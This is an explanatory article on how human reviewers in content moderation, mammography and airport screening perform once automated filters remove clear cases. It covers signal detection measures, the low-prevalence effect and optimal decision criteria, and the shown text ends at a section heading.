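# How Human Reviewers Perform When Automation Removes the Easy Cases

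## What an automatic filter leaves for human reviewers

Organisations that check large numbers of items, such as medical scans, airport luggage, manufactured parts or social media posts, often let software settle the cases that look clear and have human reviewers judge the rest. The main reason is volume. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, which comes to four million posts per reviewer per month.

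Dividing the work this way leaves reviewers with fewer cases, and those cases are far from a random sample of the original set. Research on how people cope with such selections comes from several fields with different vocabularies, so this section uses three shared terms. A *target* is the thing a reviewer looks for, such as a tumour, a weapon, a defect or a rule-breaking post. *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of cases in a set that contain a target. The *filtered queue* is the set of cases left for people after the software has settled the ones it scores with high confidence.

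### How a score routes cases

A classifier gives each case a score that rises with the evidence for a target, but the score alone doesn't decide what happens to the case. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two steps: a model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a different system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human review. The second step usually uses two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) gives the rule for a score between 0 and 1. The system records an automatic negative if the score is below the lower threshold, records an automatic positive if it is at or above the upper threshold, and sends every other case to a person. Researchers call this handover *deferral*.

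Different operators set the thresholds on different grounds. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, worked with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, roughly 70% of which contain no animal. They chose the pair of thresholds that gave the model and human together the highest accuracy under a cap on how many images people would have to review, which meant deferring 1% of the images. In the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the size of the workforce determines the threshold. Moderators receive the tweets ranked most hateful in each language, up to the number they can read. One simulation reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* set its cut-off in advance to exclude about half of the examinations. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical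 framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, say it is unclear how to set such a "rule-out" threshold.

Norway's breast-screening programme invites women aged 50 to 69 to a mammogram every two years, and two radiologists read each examination independently. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) used a commercial AI system to score 99,489 past examinations for risk from 1 to 10. The manufacturer treats 1–7 as low risk, 8–9 as intermediate and 10 as high. Screening had found cancer in 688 of the examinations, or 0.7%. If software had cleared every examination scored 1–7, the radiologists would have had 70.8% fewer to read, but 21 of the 688 cancers (3.1%) would have been among those cleared. Prevalence in the remaining 29,042 examinations would have been 2.3%, more than three times the original figure.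 The software would also have cleared 64 of the 195 cancers that doctors diagnosed only later, between screening rounds, though the radiologists had not caught those at screening either.

Content moderation typically uses both thresholds. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, describes automated checks on content before it appears. Content goes up if the checks find no violation. If they find a possible violation, the system removes the content automatically when confidence is high and otherwise passes it to moderators. Automatic removal is for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. TikTok's moderators also get user reports, appeals and some videos with high view counts, so a real queue contains more than items that score between the two thresholds.

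### Hits, false alarms, d′ and the criterion

Two proportions describe a reviewer's performance on any queue. The *hit rate*, H, known in medicine as sensitivity, is the share of targets that the reviewer reports. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of target-free cases that the reviewer reports as containing a target. It equals one minus the medical measure called specificity. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who reports every case has a perfect hit rate.

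Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, turns the pair into two more informative numbers. The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence in the reviewer's mind. Cases with targets produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer reports a target whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. *Discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in standard deviations: how well the reviewer can tell targets from non-targets, wherever the cut-off lies. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between those averages. A positive c is conservative (the reviewer demands a lot of evidence before reporting) and a negative c is liberal. The formulas are:

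d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use the example of an observer with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and c = −(1.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5, a liberal criterion. If the same observer becomes more cautious and moves the cut-off up by one standard deviation, the z values drop to 0.5 and −1.5, the hit rate to 69.15% and the false-alarm rate to 6.68%. The observer now misses far more targets because c has risen from −0.5 to +0.5, but d′ is still 2, so they distinguish targets from non-targets as well as before.

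This is why a fall in the hit rate is ambiguous until someone also looks at the false alarms. In 1949 L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that this was a disturbing mystery until differing criteria turned out to be part of the explanation. Researchers still measure discriminability and criterion to explain such disagreements. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) computed both for six examiners who judged the same 149 salivary-gland lesions, and found that the examiners differed on both.

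d′ is independent of the criterion if both distributions are normal and equally spread out, but Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly suspect. Testing this assumption requires graded confidence ratings because yes-or-no decisions are not enough. If the assumption fails, a reviewer who merely becomes more cautious can appear to have gained or lost skill. Having few targets can also complicate the calculation. A reviewer who finds all ten targets in a batch has a hit rate of 1, whose z value is infinite, so analysts commonly substitute (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of targets, which gives 0.95.

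### Three filters, 100,000 cases

Some filters only approve clearly acceptable items. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) proposes one for a programming forum. Reviewers would first see the edits with a high predicted chance of rejection, and the forum could automatically accept the low-risk ones after a waiting period. Other filters only remove clear violations, such as software that deletes copies of known illegal images and leaves everything else to other checks. Some filters, such as TikTok's, do both.

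The effect of each filter on prevalence can be calculated. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 cases contain a target, a prevalence of 1%. In this example, which uses round numbers for the software's performance, a filter that clears obvious negatives removes 80% of the 99,000 non-targets and mistakenly removes 3% of the targets. A filter that acts on obvious positives removes 600 clear targets and mistakenly removes 100 non-targets. The two-sided filter makes all of these removals.

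| Filter | Targets left | Non-targets left | Cases in queue | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1.0% |
| Clears obvious negatives | 970 | 19,800 | 20,770 | 4.7% |
| Acts on obvious positives | 400 | 98,900 | 99,300 | 0.4% |
| Does both | 370 | 19,700 | 20,070 | 1.8% |

An automatic filter that clears negatives leaves human reviewers a queue full of targets, which is what people tend to picture when they hear that software has "removed the easy cases." A filter that acts on positives instead makes targets less than half as common as they were and barely shortens the queue.

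The odds of a target in the queue equal the original odds multiplied by the share of targets that stay, divided by the share of non-targets that stay. In the example, clearing negatives multiplies the odds by 0.97/0.20, or 4.85. Acting on positives multiplies them by about 0.4, and doing both multiplies them by about 1.9. Prevalence therefore rises if the filter removes a larger share of the non-targets than of the targets, and falls if the reverse is true. A two-sided filter can raise or lower prevalence. If the software had acted on 800 clear targets instead of 600, 170 targets would remain alongside 19,700 non-targets, and prevalence would be 0.9%, slightly below its original level.

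In the Norwegian mammograms, whether cancer became more or less common in the radiologists' queue would have depended on which scores the software handled. Clearing scores 1–7 would have roughly tripled prevalence, from 0.7% to 2.3%. But 617 of the 688 screen-detected cancers had a score of 10. If the software had also handled that group, radiologists would have been left with scores 8 and 9. By Bergan and colleagues' counts, those scores included 50 screen-detected cancers in 18,636 examinations, or 0.27%, less than half the original prevalence.

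In medicine that second threshold remains hypothetical. *An artificial intelligence-based mammography screening protocol* (2022) simulated it on 114,421 screenings. Normal examinations went to no radiologist, suspicious ones led straight to a recall, and radiologists read only those of moderate risk, which cut their workload by 62.6%. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* also simulates direct recall, but rules it out in practice because recalling women without involving a radiologist would be ethically and legally impermissible. Moderation platforms, however, routinely remove posts automatically. Clearing normal scans raises the share of cancers in the radiologists' queue, but removing posts could lower the share of violations in the moderators' queue, so a finding about those radiologists may not carry over to moderators.

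The share of targets among uncertain cases can be well below half. If scores are calibrated, meaning that 95% of the cases with a score of 0.95 contain a target, then by Muric and Minton's formulas, prevalence in the queue is the average score of the cases in it. That average is near 0.5 if the operator defers the cases with scores closest to 0.5, which is the best policy when all errors are equally harmful and reviewers make none. An operator who fears misses more than false alarms will set the lower threshold well below 0.5, and if most cases score low, the queue will consist largely of probable non-targets.

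The mix of posts a filter leaves for reviewers can also change. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", which raises the upper threshold. If the posts that now escape automatic removal go to reviewers, violations become more common in the human queue. If the platform instead waits for users to report them, as Meta said it would for less severe violations, many may never reach a reviewer. Even with fixed thresholds, the mix can change because the kinds of posts that arrive vary over time, as Lykouris and Weng point out.

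All of this happens even before the reviewers themselves change. The cautious observer from the earlier example has a hit rate of 69.15% and a false-alarm rate of 6.68%. If this observer applied the same skill and criterion to all three queues, about 34% of their reports would be correct behind the filter that clears negatives, 16% behind the two-sided filter, and 4% behind the filter that acts on positives.

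### What changes for the reviewer

Whether skill and criterion stay the same is an empirical question, but researchers who model deferral mostly assume that they do. Muric and Minton treat the human reviewer as perfect, and Lykouris and Weng let reviewers observe a post's true harmfulness. Bondi and colleagues object that in most earlier work, researchers assumed people behave the same inside a deferral system as outside it. There are three reasons to doubt that assumption.

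One is prevalence itself. People may search differently, or demand a different amount of evidence, when targets become rarer or more common.

Filtering also changes the difficulty of the task, because the non-targets that remain tend to resemble targets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports that, among the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest for hatefulness, an average of 38% across languages contained profane or aggressive language aimed at no protected group. A moderator who reads only those tweets has to tell hate speech from other abuse, which is harder than telling it from ordinary conversation. If the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for people, d′ can be lower on the filtered queue without any loss of skill.

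The third is the loss of clear examples. TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5% of uploads, and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that automation detected and took down 152.6 million of them, or 87%. If automatic removal mostly catches the plainest violations, as TikTok says, moderators now rarely see one. Plainly harmless posts are also disappearing from their queues. Meta wrote in 2024 that its reviewers used to spend too much time on clearly non-violating content and could now focus more on "severe, viral, nuanced, novel and complex content". Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes AI taking on more of the enforcement while people keep the most complex and high-impact decisions.

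The three changes don't have to occur together. A filter that removes harmless cases makes targets more common in the queue, and reviewers still see obvious targets every day. A filter that acts on targets removes the obvious ones, which makes targets rarer in the queue but leaves the plainly harmless cases.

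## Why people miss rare targets

When targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Of the filters described above, it is most worrying for those that remove obvious targets, because removing them makes the remaining targets rarer.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays of luggage and reported whether each image contained one. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. Earlier experiments on vigilance had also found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. In this study, the image stayed on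 the screen until the volunteer answered.

The effect has since turned up in many other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for a horizontal line among vertical ones, as well as tasks involving driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe compares it to looking for lions. Someone asked to watch for lions in a city park won't look for long, and will hesitate to shout at a glimpse of light brown fur. On safari in the Serengeti, the same person might search all day and shout at once. Stopping early and hesitating are sensible where lions are rare, but they are a problem for someone whose job is to find the few that appear.

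### Two thresholds

In the lion example, the person searches for less time and needs more evidence before reporting anything. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) bases its account of the effect on these two separate changes.

In this account, a person inspects the items in an image one after another. They report a target if the evidence that an item is one meets their *identification threshold*, and otherwise move on. If they reach their *quitting threshold* without reporting a target, they answer that none is present, even if they haven't looked at everything. When targets are rare, the identification threshold goes up and the quitting threshold comes down. People then miss some targets because they never look at them, and others because they look and aren't convinced.

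Small changes in both thresholds can combine to cause many more misses. Suppose a searcher inspects the target in 95% of the images that have one, and recognises 95% of the targets they inspect. They will miss about 10% of all targets. If both figures drop to 85%, they will miss about 28%.

Wolfe and Van Wert tested the account by varying prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The volunteers' criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" followed the wave, but their d′ and the time they took to report a target did not. A general tendency to hurry when targets are rare would not explain these results, because it should have made both kinds of answer faster. Wolfe and Van Wert also rejected models with a single criterion for the whole image, which would not explain the results either.

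More recent work sometimes describes the identification step differently. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a person accumulates evidence about an item until it reaches either a "target" or a "distractor" boundary, and low prevalence moves the starting point closer to "distractor". The practical effect is much the same, since a rare target still has to look more convincing before anyone reports it.

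Early quitting makes the standard measures harder to interpret. People who stop searching early also inspect fewer harmless items that could fool them, so their false-alarm rate can fall along with their hit rate. If an analyst has only the final yes-or-no answers, some of the early quitting will look like a more conservative criterion.

### Do people just press the wrong key?

A more mundane explanation for the 2005 result is that, after hundreds of images without a tool, volunteers may press "no" out of habit even when they have seen the tool. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this by letting people take back their last answer.

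Twenty young adults searched for tools among photographs of toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables. Each did 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Half of the participants could press a key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer.

| Misses | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction possible | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction possible, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
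| Correction possible, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

With corrections counted, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. Of the corrections people made with the key, 94.4% fixed misses. Even people without the key seemed to notice some of their mistakes. They answered 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the extra misses were mostly errors of action.

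Signal detection measures cannot distinguish a person who sees the tool and presses "no" out of habit from one who sees something tool-like and decides against reporting it, because both responses count as misses. For the people without a correction key, the average hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. These values are rough because the whole group made only about seven false alarms at the higher prevalence and six at the lower. The pattern looks like a criterion shift, but some of the misses could be habitual "no" responses.

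Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). They also let people correct their answers, but used realistic baggage images, and the prevalence effect remained. The difference in images probably matters. Fleck and Mitroff showed separate objects on a white background, so a person who had glimpsed a hammer would realise it a moment later and could correct the answer. In an X-ray of a packed bag, objects overlap, so a searcher may never recognise the weapon and would then have no reason to correct the answer.

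Slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough either. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including forced slowing and having searchers work in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection, which was inserting bursts of common targets with feedback (discussed in a later section). Fleck and Mitroff suggested that slowing may have failed because volunteers penalised for fast answers simply waited before starting to search, or because the delay was too short to overcome the habit of pressing "no". Those are fair objections to that experiment, but they don't explain the misses in baggage searches where people could correct their answers.

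In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), Hout and colleagues had volunteers look for two kinds of target at once, one common and one rare. Half of all trials contained a target, so "no" was not the habitual answer, but volunteers still missed a larger share of the rare targets. The effect persisted when the experimenters showed items in a rapid sequence and asked for an answer only at the end, so that volunteers could not quit early. Eye tracking showed that volunteers looked straight at a rare target and failed to detect it on 12% to 34% of trials, depending on the condition. This is evidence against the idea that people see rare targets but press the wrong key.

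So motor errors explain some misses, particularly in fast tasks with easily recognised targets, but not misses in general. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that the explanation applied to radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and sees fewer than 100 images a day. Airport screeners, who spend about 3 to 5 seconds on a bag, are closer to the laboratory task. A content moderator who clears hundreds of posts an hour with a keyboard shortcut might make similar errors, which an undo button could help correct.

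### Targets that people never look at, and targets they look at and miss

Long before this dispute, radiologists were using eye tracking to sort errors into three types, which Wolfe (2016) describes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the reader examines the target at length but still doesn't report it. Researchers have traditionally found the three in roughly equal numbers in flat images of bone, breast and lung, though Wolfe suspects that search errors make up more of the total now that radiologists scroll through stacks of image slices.

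Researchers disagree about which of these grows most when targets become rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most low-prevalence misses to incomplete search, in which the person answers "absent" without looking at the target. *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, puts more weight on people looking at a rare target and failing to identify it. It adds that searchers tend to look at each object at most once, so they get no second chance to identify it. The two-threshold account predicts both kinds of miss, in proportions that depend on the images. A searcher can leave more unexamined in a crowded suitcase than in a photograph with one possible violation in the middle.

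An organisation could mark the parts of an image that a reviewer hasn't looked at. This might help with targets the reviewer never inspected, but it won't lead them to report an ambiguous shape they have already dismissed.

### Kinds of target that almost never appear

A target can also be rare because it is an uncommon kind of target. In mammography, cancer is present in roughly 0.5% of examinations, but architectural distortion, one sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Frequencies this low are hard to study in the laboratory, because a volunteer would need 10,000 trials to see five such targets.

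Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of trials of *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search X-rayed bags for forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each halving of the frequency lowered the detection rate by a similar amount.

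The participants were playing a phone game, and some of the gap may come from items that are harder to spot. Still, frequency accounts for a lot of it. A filtered queue can therefore contain many violations overall but so few of one kind that reviewers miss most of them, and the overall prevalence figure wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Airport officers and radiologists

Professionals can also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even though they have training, experience and much stronger reasons to care about a miss. For *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and colleagues tested 125 newly trained airport security officers as part of their final evaluation. The officers searched five sets of simulated bags. Threats appeared in half of the bags in the fourth set and in at most 5% of the bags in each of the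 others. The officers found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

The fourth set was also the only one with feedback on each answer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from prevalence alone. These officers were new to the job, but the study does show that completing professional training doesn't eliminate the effect.

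The best-known test of experienced professionals took place in a working hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a Boston breast-screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were inserted, and none reported recognising one. The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

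The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so most of the missed tumours were visible. The false-alarm rate was lower in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% versus 27%), as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

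With the formulas from the previous section, these averages give a c of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, which is the expected criterion shift. But d′ also drops, from about 1.8 to 1.4. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size with only 50 cancers, and treating 14 people with different habits as one observer further complicates the calculation. Still, the drop makes the study weaker evidence for a pure criterion shift than for the rise in misses.

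The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and recalling a healthy woman would have had no consequences. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so it is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. They add that no experiment can vary prevalence alone, because radiologists would notice immediately if half of their real patients had cancer, and no one can ask them to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. Their reasoning seems right, but the size of the prevalence effect remains uncertain. Wolfe has suggested that low prevalence may account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening. That figure extrapolates from one hospital and 50 selected, fairly subtle cancers, so it is a reason to worry but not a reliable estimate.

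Studies have found similar results for cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. Together, the studies of professionals make it unlikely that only bored students miss rare targets.

### Why one large radiology study found no effect

Gur, Rockette, Armfield and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2003). They had 14 readers interpret chest X-rays at prevalences from 28% down to 2%, and found no measurable change in the area under the ROC curve. Fleck and Mitroff cited this study as a reason to look elsewhere for the causes of radiologists' errors.

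An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a reader's hit rate against their false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. To draw one, researchers ask the reader to rate how confident they are that each case is diseased. They then take each rating in turn as the cut-off and calculate both rates as if the reader had reported every case rated at or above it. The area under the curve is the chance that the reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

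A pure criterion shift can't change the area under the ROC curve. The cautious and liberal versions of the observer in the previous section have the same d′, so under the same assumptions both lie on a single curve, with an area of about 0.92. Becoming more cautious only moves the observer down and to the left along that curve. Similarly, if a reader lowers every confidence rating by the same amount, the diseased cases still rank above the healthy ones as often as before, but the reader would recall fewer patients and miss more disease.

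So the unchanged area under the curve is good evidence that readers didn't become much worse at telling disease from health between 28% and 2% prevalence. It is also some evidence against very early quitting in that setting, because lesions that readers never looked at would tend to get low ratings and reduce the area. But it is little help in estimating how many diseased patients a reader would send home. Evans and colleagues recount that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, in a way consistent with a criterion shift. The two radiology studies therefore conflict much less than they first appear to, since one measured the curve and the other measured the errors at the reader's actual position on it.

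### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test of whether criterion or discriminability changes. It combines 62 effects from 29 publications on visual search. Each effect compares a low-prevalence condition (1–30%, mostly between 2% and 5%) with a medium one (40–60%). The effects are measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

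People were more conservative when targets were rare. For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. This is a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, not 1.8 units of c, and it is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted low prevalence from medium. For d′, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which rules out a large average loss of discriminability but not a small one. The effects varied a lot between studies. Caruso and colleagues expect the criterion effect in a future study to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, all in the same direction but from very large to negligible in size.

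They then looked for features of the studies that might explain the variation:

- Feedback after every trial went with a larger criterion shift than no feedback, by 0.97.
- A larger gap in prevalence between the two conditions also went with a larger shift, by about 0.05 for each percentage point.
- Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Neither did studies with different time limits, nor the types of image for which there were enough data.
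- Summaries of performance after a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from one publication.

Caruso and colleagues ran 24 of these comparisons, and only those for trial-by-trial feedback (p = 0.034) and prevalence gap (p = 0.015) were statistically significant. That many tests would produce about one such result by chance, so neither finding would be very convincing alone. Other experiments support the feedback finding. When people identified cancerous blood cells or spotted road hazards, low prevalence made them more conservative only if they received feedback. This is probably because most feedback in these tasks amounts to "correct, there was nothing there", which keeps reminding people how rare targets are.

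Feedback isn't strictly necessary, though. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and misses still tripled among people who couldn't correct their answers. But they announced the prevalence before each set of trials, which may have had the same effect. People's expectations seem to matter more than how they formed. Without feedback or a stated prevalence, reviewers may even shift the other way and start counting milder cases as targets, which a later section covers.

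Some evidence suggests that −1.80 is too large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the likelier cause. They had to leave out more than half of roughly 140 eligible effects because the publications didn't report enough data. However, where details were missing, they used a conservative formula that makes some effects look smaller than they were. The direction of the shift is among the most secure findings in this literature, but its average size is less certain. Many working reviewers also get no prompt feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the shift that occurs on the job.

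For a filtered queue, the biggest gap in the evidence is at very low prevalence. In the earlier worked example, a filter that acted on obvious positives lowered prevalence from 1% to 0.4%. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the prevalence gap and the criterion shift, which implies that a drop of 0.6 percentage points would barely shift the criterion. On the logarithmic curve from *Airport Scanner*, detection could fall substantially because targets have become less than half as common. Few laboratory studies have gone below 1%, so the meta-analysis can't establish which relation holds for queues like this one.

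## How reviewers move their threshold when targets become more or less common

When targets are rare, a suspicious-looking case is more likely to be a false lead, so reviewers should require more evidence before reporting it. Shifting the threshold is an error only when reviewers move it too far or not far enough for the change in how common targets are.

### The best criterion

To minimize expected loss, a reviewer who has examined a case should report it, rather than let it go, if the probability that it contains a target times the loss from a miss exceeds the probability that it doesn't times the loss from a false alarm.

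Those probabilities depend on the evidence and on the prevalence, p. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a target are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often targets produce that much evidence than non-targets do. So the reviewer should report the case whenever the likelihood ratio is above

[(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If both distributions of evidence are normal and equally spread, the likelihood ratio at a distance x above their midpoint is e^(d′x). Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for x gives the best criterion, c*:

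c* = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

Because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the effects of prevalence and payoffs on the best criterion add up, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 100,000 cases and three filters.

| Filter | Prevalence | c*, equal costs, d′ = 2 | c*, a miss costs 20 times as much, d′ = 2 | c*, equal costs, d′ = 1.4 |
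|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.30 | 0.80 | – |
| Clears obvious negatives | 4.7% | 1.51 | 0.01 | 2.15 |
| Acts on obvious positives | 0.4% | 2.76 | 1.26 | 3.94 |
| Does both | 1.8% | 1.99 | 0.49 | 2.84 |

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, automatically clearing the obvious negatives lowers the best criterion from about 2.3 to 1.5 if misses and false alarms are equally bad, and from 0.8 to almost 0 if a miss is 20 times as bad. Automatically acting on the obvious positives raises the best criterion, meaning that reviewers do best by requiring stronger evidence before they flag a case.

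When misses and false alarms count equally and prevalence is 1%, an observer with a d′ of 2 makes the fewest errors with a criterion of 2.3, but finds only about 10% of the targets. A more liberal criterion would add more false alarms than hits. Few organisations would want a reviewer who misses so many targets, since most care more about misses than false alarms. But a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will drift towards this criterion.

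Keeping the same criterion can also do harm. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the reviewer keeps the old criterion of 0.8 after the filter has cleared the obvious negatives. They will miss about 408 of the 970 remaining targets and raise about 710 false alarms. With a criterion of 0, they would miss about 154 and raise about 3,140. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the total is about 8,870 units with the old criterion and 6,220 with a criterion of 0, so keeping the old one does 43% more harm.

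Filtering may also make the remaining cases harder to tell apart. If d′ drops to 1.4, the equal-cost optimum behind the same filter is about 2.15, slightly below the original 2.3. Higher prevalence calls for a more liberal criterion, but lower d′ calls for a more conservative one, because weaker evidence should count for less against the prior odds, so the two changes partly cancel.

How far they cancel depends on whether the software and the reviewer rely on the same evidence. If the software's score reflects only things the reviewer can also see and weigh, a post that had a 30% chance of breaking the rules before the filter still has a 30% chance after it, whatever happened to the other posts. The reviewer should treat it exactly as before. If the software also uses something the reviewer can't see, the reviewer gains new information from knowing that a case survived the filter. At the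 extreme, where the two kinds of evidence are related only because both depend on whether there is a target, d′ stays at 2 and the full shift from 2.3 to 1.5 is correct. Most real queues probably lie in between, so a manager can't determine the right threshold from prevalence alone.

### Most people move too little

People usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, as Green and Swets described in their 1966 textbook on signal detection theory. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (Healy and Kubovy, 1977), people judged whether a five-digit number represented the height of a man or a woman. Their thresholds moved with the prior probabilities in the direction the theory specifies. Healy and Kubovy used the task again in 1981 to study why people move their thresholds too little.

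Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found the same shortfall when they told participants the odds. They showed 319 people two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which square had more. Some cues indicated that one side was three times more likely to be correct, and others indicated that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. An ideal observer would shift their threshold equally for both. The participants shifted theirs less than the optimum in every condition, and less for rewards than for probabilities.

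The probability cues were right 66% of the time, not 75%, which would justify a somewhat smaller shift. But the participants got no feedback that could have revealed this, and their criteria were the same in both halves of the experiment. Their d′ also fell when a cue favoured one side. With uneven odds, a person has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to overrule the cue, as well as which side it favours, which is all they have to judge with even odds. In Zheng and colleagues' model, the loss comes from noise in that finer judgement.

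One proposed explanation for the shortfall is *probability matching*, in which people report targets about as often as targets occur. At 1% prevalence, they would report targets in 1% of cases. With a d′ of 2, this implies a criterion of about 1.5, well below the 2.3 that would minimize total errors. Reviewers who match make more errors overall but find about 32% of the targets instead of 10%, so adjusting too little to rare targets has some benefit if misses are more serious than false alarms.

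Another explanation is that people misjudge how strong the evidence is. In numerical versions of the task, they overestimated high probabilities and underestimated low ones. Someone who overestimates the strength of weak evidence will give too little weight to how common targets are, and so will use a criterion that is too moderate.

The mammography study from the previous section shows how hard it is to diagnose under-adjustment outside the laboratory. Prevalence was 50% in the reading session and about 1% in the clinic. Under the formula, with d′ at its laboratory value of 1.8, c should rise by about 2.6 if a miss is equally bad relative to a false alarm in both places. The radiologists' criterion rose by only about 0.44. But a miss was worse in the clinic, where it could harm a patient. With the clinic d′ of 1.4, the radiologists' criterion there would have been optimal if a miss was roughly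 80 times as bad as a false alarm, while their laboratory criterion would have been optimal if a miss was less than twice as bad. Hit and false-alarm rates can't show whether the radiologists under-adjusted or adjusted quite well to much higher stakes.

### Some people hardly move at all

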